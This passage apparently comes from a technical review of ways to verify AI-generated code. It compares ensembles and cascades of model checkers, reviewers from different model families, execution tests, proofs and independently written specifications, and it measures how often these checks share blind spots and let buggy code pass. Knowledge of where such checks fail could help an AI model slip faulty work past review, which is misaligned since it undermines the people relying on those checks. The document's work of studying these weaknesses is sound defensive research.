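CodeX-Verify's best pair of checkers caught one more bug than its best single checker, but all four together missed two of the bugs that the pair had caught. CodeX-Verify combines its checkers' scores into one verdict, so an extra checker can turn a refusal into a pass. A cascade can't lose bugs this way, because one refusal stops the code.

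Rajan measured correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 between the checkers' scores and takes this as a sign that they catch different bugs. But Rajan acknowledges that the study didn't measure correlation separately for buggy and correct code, so the results don't show whether the checkers miss the same buggy programs, which is what matters for a cascade.

Other studies give better support for combining checks. Mixed groups of models did better than single-model groups for all twelve models that Nogueira and colleagues tried in groups of three, and extra judges helped on GPQA. Rajan also cites a method that asks a model for several programs from reworded prompts, runs them all, and treats any disagreement as a sign of a bug. It reportedly caught 75% of bugs, with false alarms on 8.6% of correct programs. That result comes from different tasks, so it can't be compared fairly with CodeX-Verify,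 but it suggests that even versions with correlated failures disagree often enough to be useful.

### Ways to reduce shared errors

A team that uses one model to review its packet filter could add a reviewer from another model family, run the code, require a proof, or have someone else write the specification. The evidence for these options differs considerably in strength and kind.

Using another model family is the best-measured option, and its effect is modest. In Nogueira's groups of five, it raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 0.24 to 0.44. Iyengar looked at Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B attempting the same mathematics problems. Mixing them would have solved another 5% of the problems if their failures were independent, but it solved only another 1.6%. The choice of partner model matters more than the number of model families.

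Running code provides information that reading it cannot. It also avoids one kind of shared error, because a plausible comment or familiar style doesn't affect the program's output. But checking that output requires a correct answer to compare it with. Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested this on problems from the contest site AtCoder. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, 50 tests exposed every known wrong submission for 11.3% of problems. This rose to 23.4% when a correct human-written program supplied the outputs. Much of the benefit of execution therefore depends on an independent source of answers, as OpenSSH was for Philipp's agents.

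Ma, Zhang and colleagues got their best model-generated tests when they also gave the model correct solutions and wrong submissions from human programmers. Even then, the tests exposed every known wrong submission for only about a third of the problems in their benchmark. Adding more random tests brought steadily smaller gains, because most of them caught the same errors.

A sound proof check can't repeat the author's errors about the property it covers, so the only errors they can share are in the specification and the assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured how often proofs and model reviewers let through the same bad code, so the case for proof relies on logic and individual examples, such as the swapped SSH values.

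Only an independently written specification directly addresses a misread request, and it has the weakest experimental support. In all three of Zietsman's experiments, executable examples of the required behavior caught every bug, but whoever wrote them already knew what the bugs were. An accident in the second experiment is more informative. The functions' descriptions originally stated the professional conventions, and Zietsman had to remove those conventions because the reviewer could compare the code with the description. Zietsman also cites an industrial study in which developers adopted far more of a model's review comments when the model worked from human-written specifications, although adoption doesn't show that the comments caught more bugs.

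Specifications in different formats are not necessarily independent. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, but one person had written them all, so the same misunderstanding could appear in all three. In another project, researchers wrote two specifications independently and used formal methods to compare them before any programming began, which exposed mistakes while they were still easy to fix.

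For the packet filter, a second engineer could write the rules for port 23 from the original request, without seeing the agent's version or its tests. A solver could then search for a packet that the two specifications treat differently. If one drops fragmented packets and the other keeps them, the team can ask the user which behavior they want. The comparison would not reveal a misconception that both engineers share, like the one the students had about angles.
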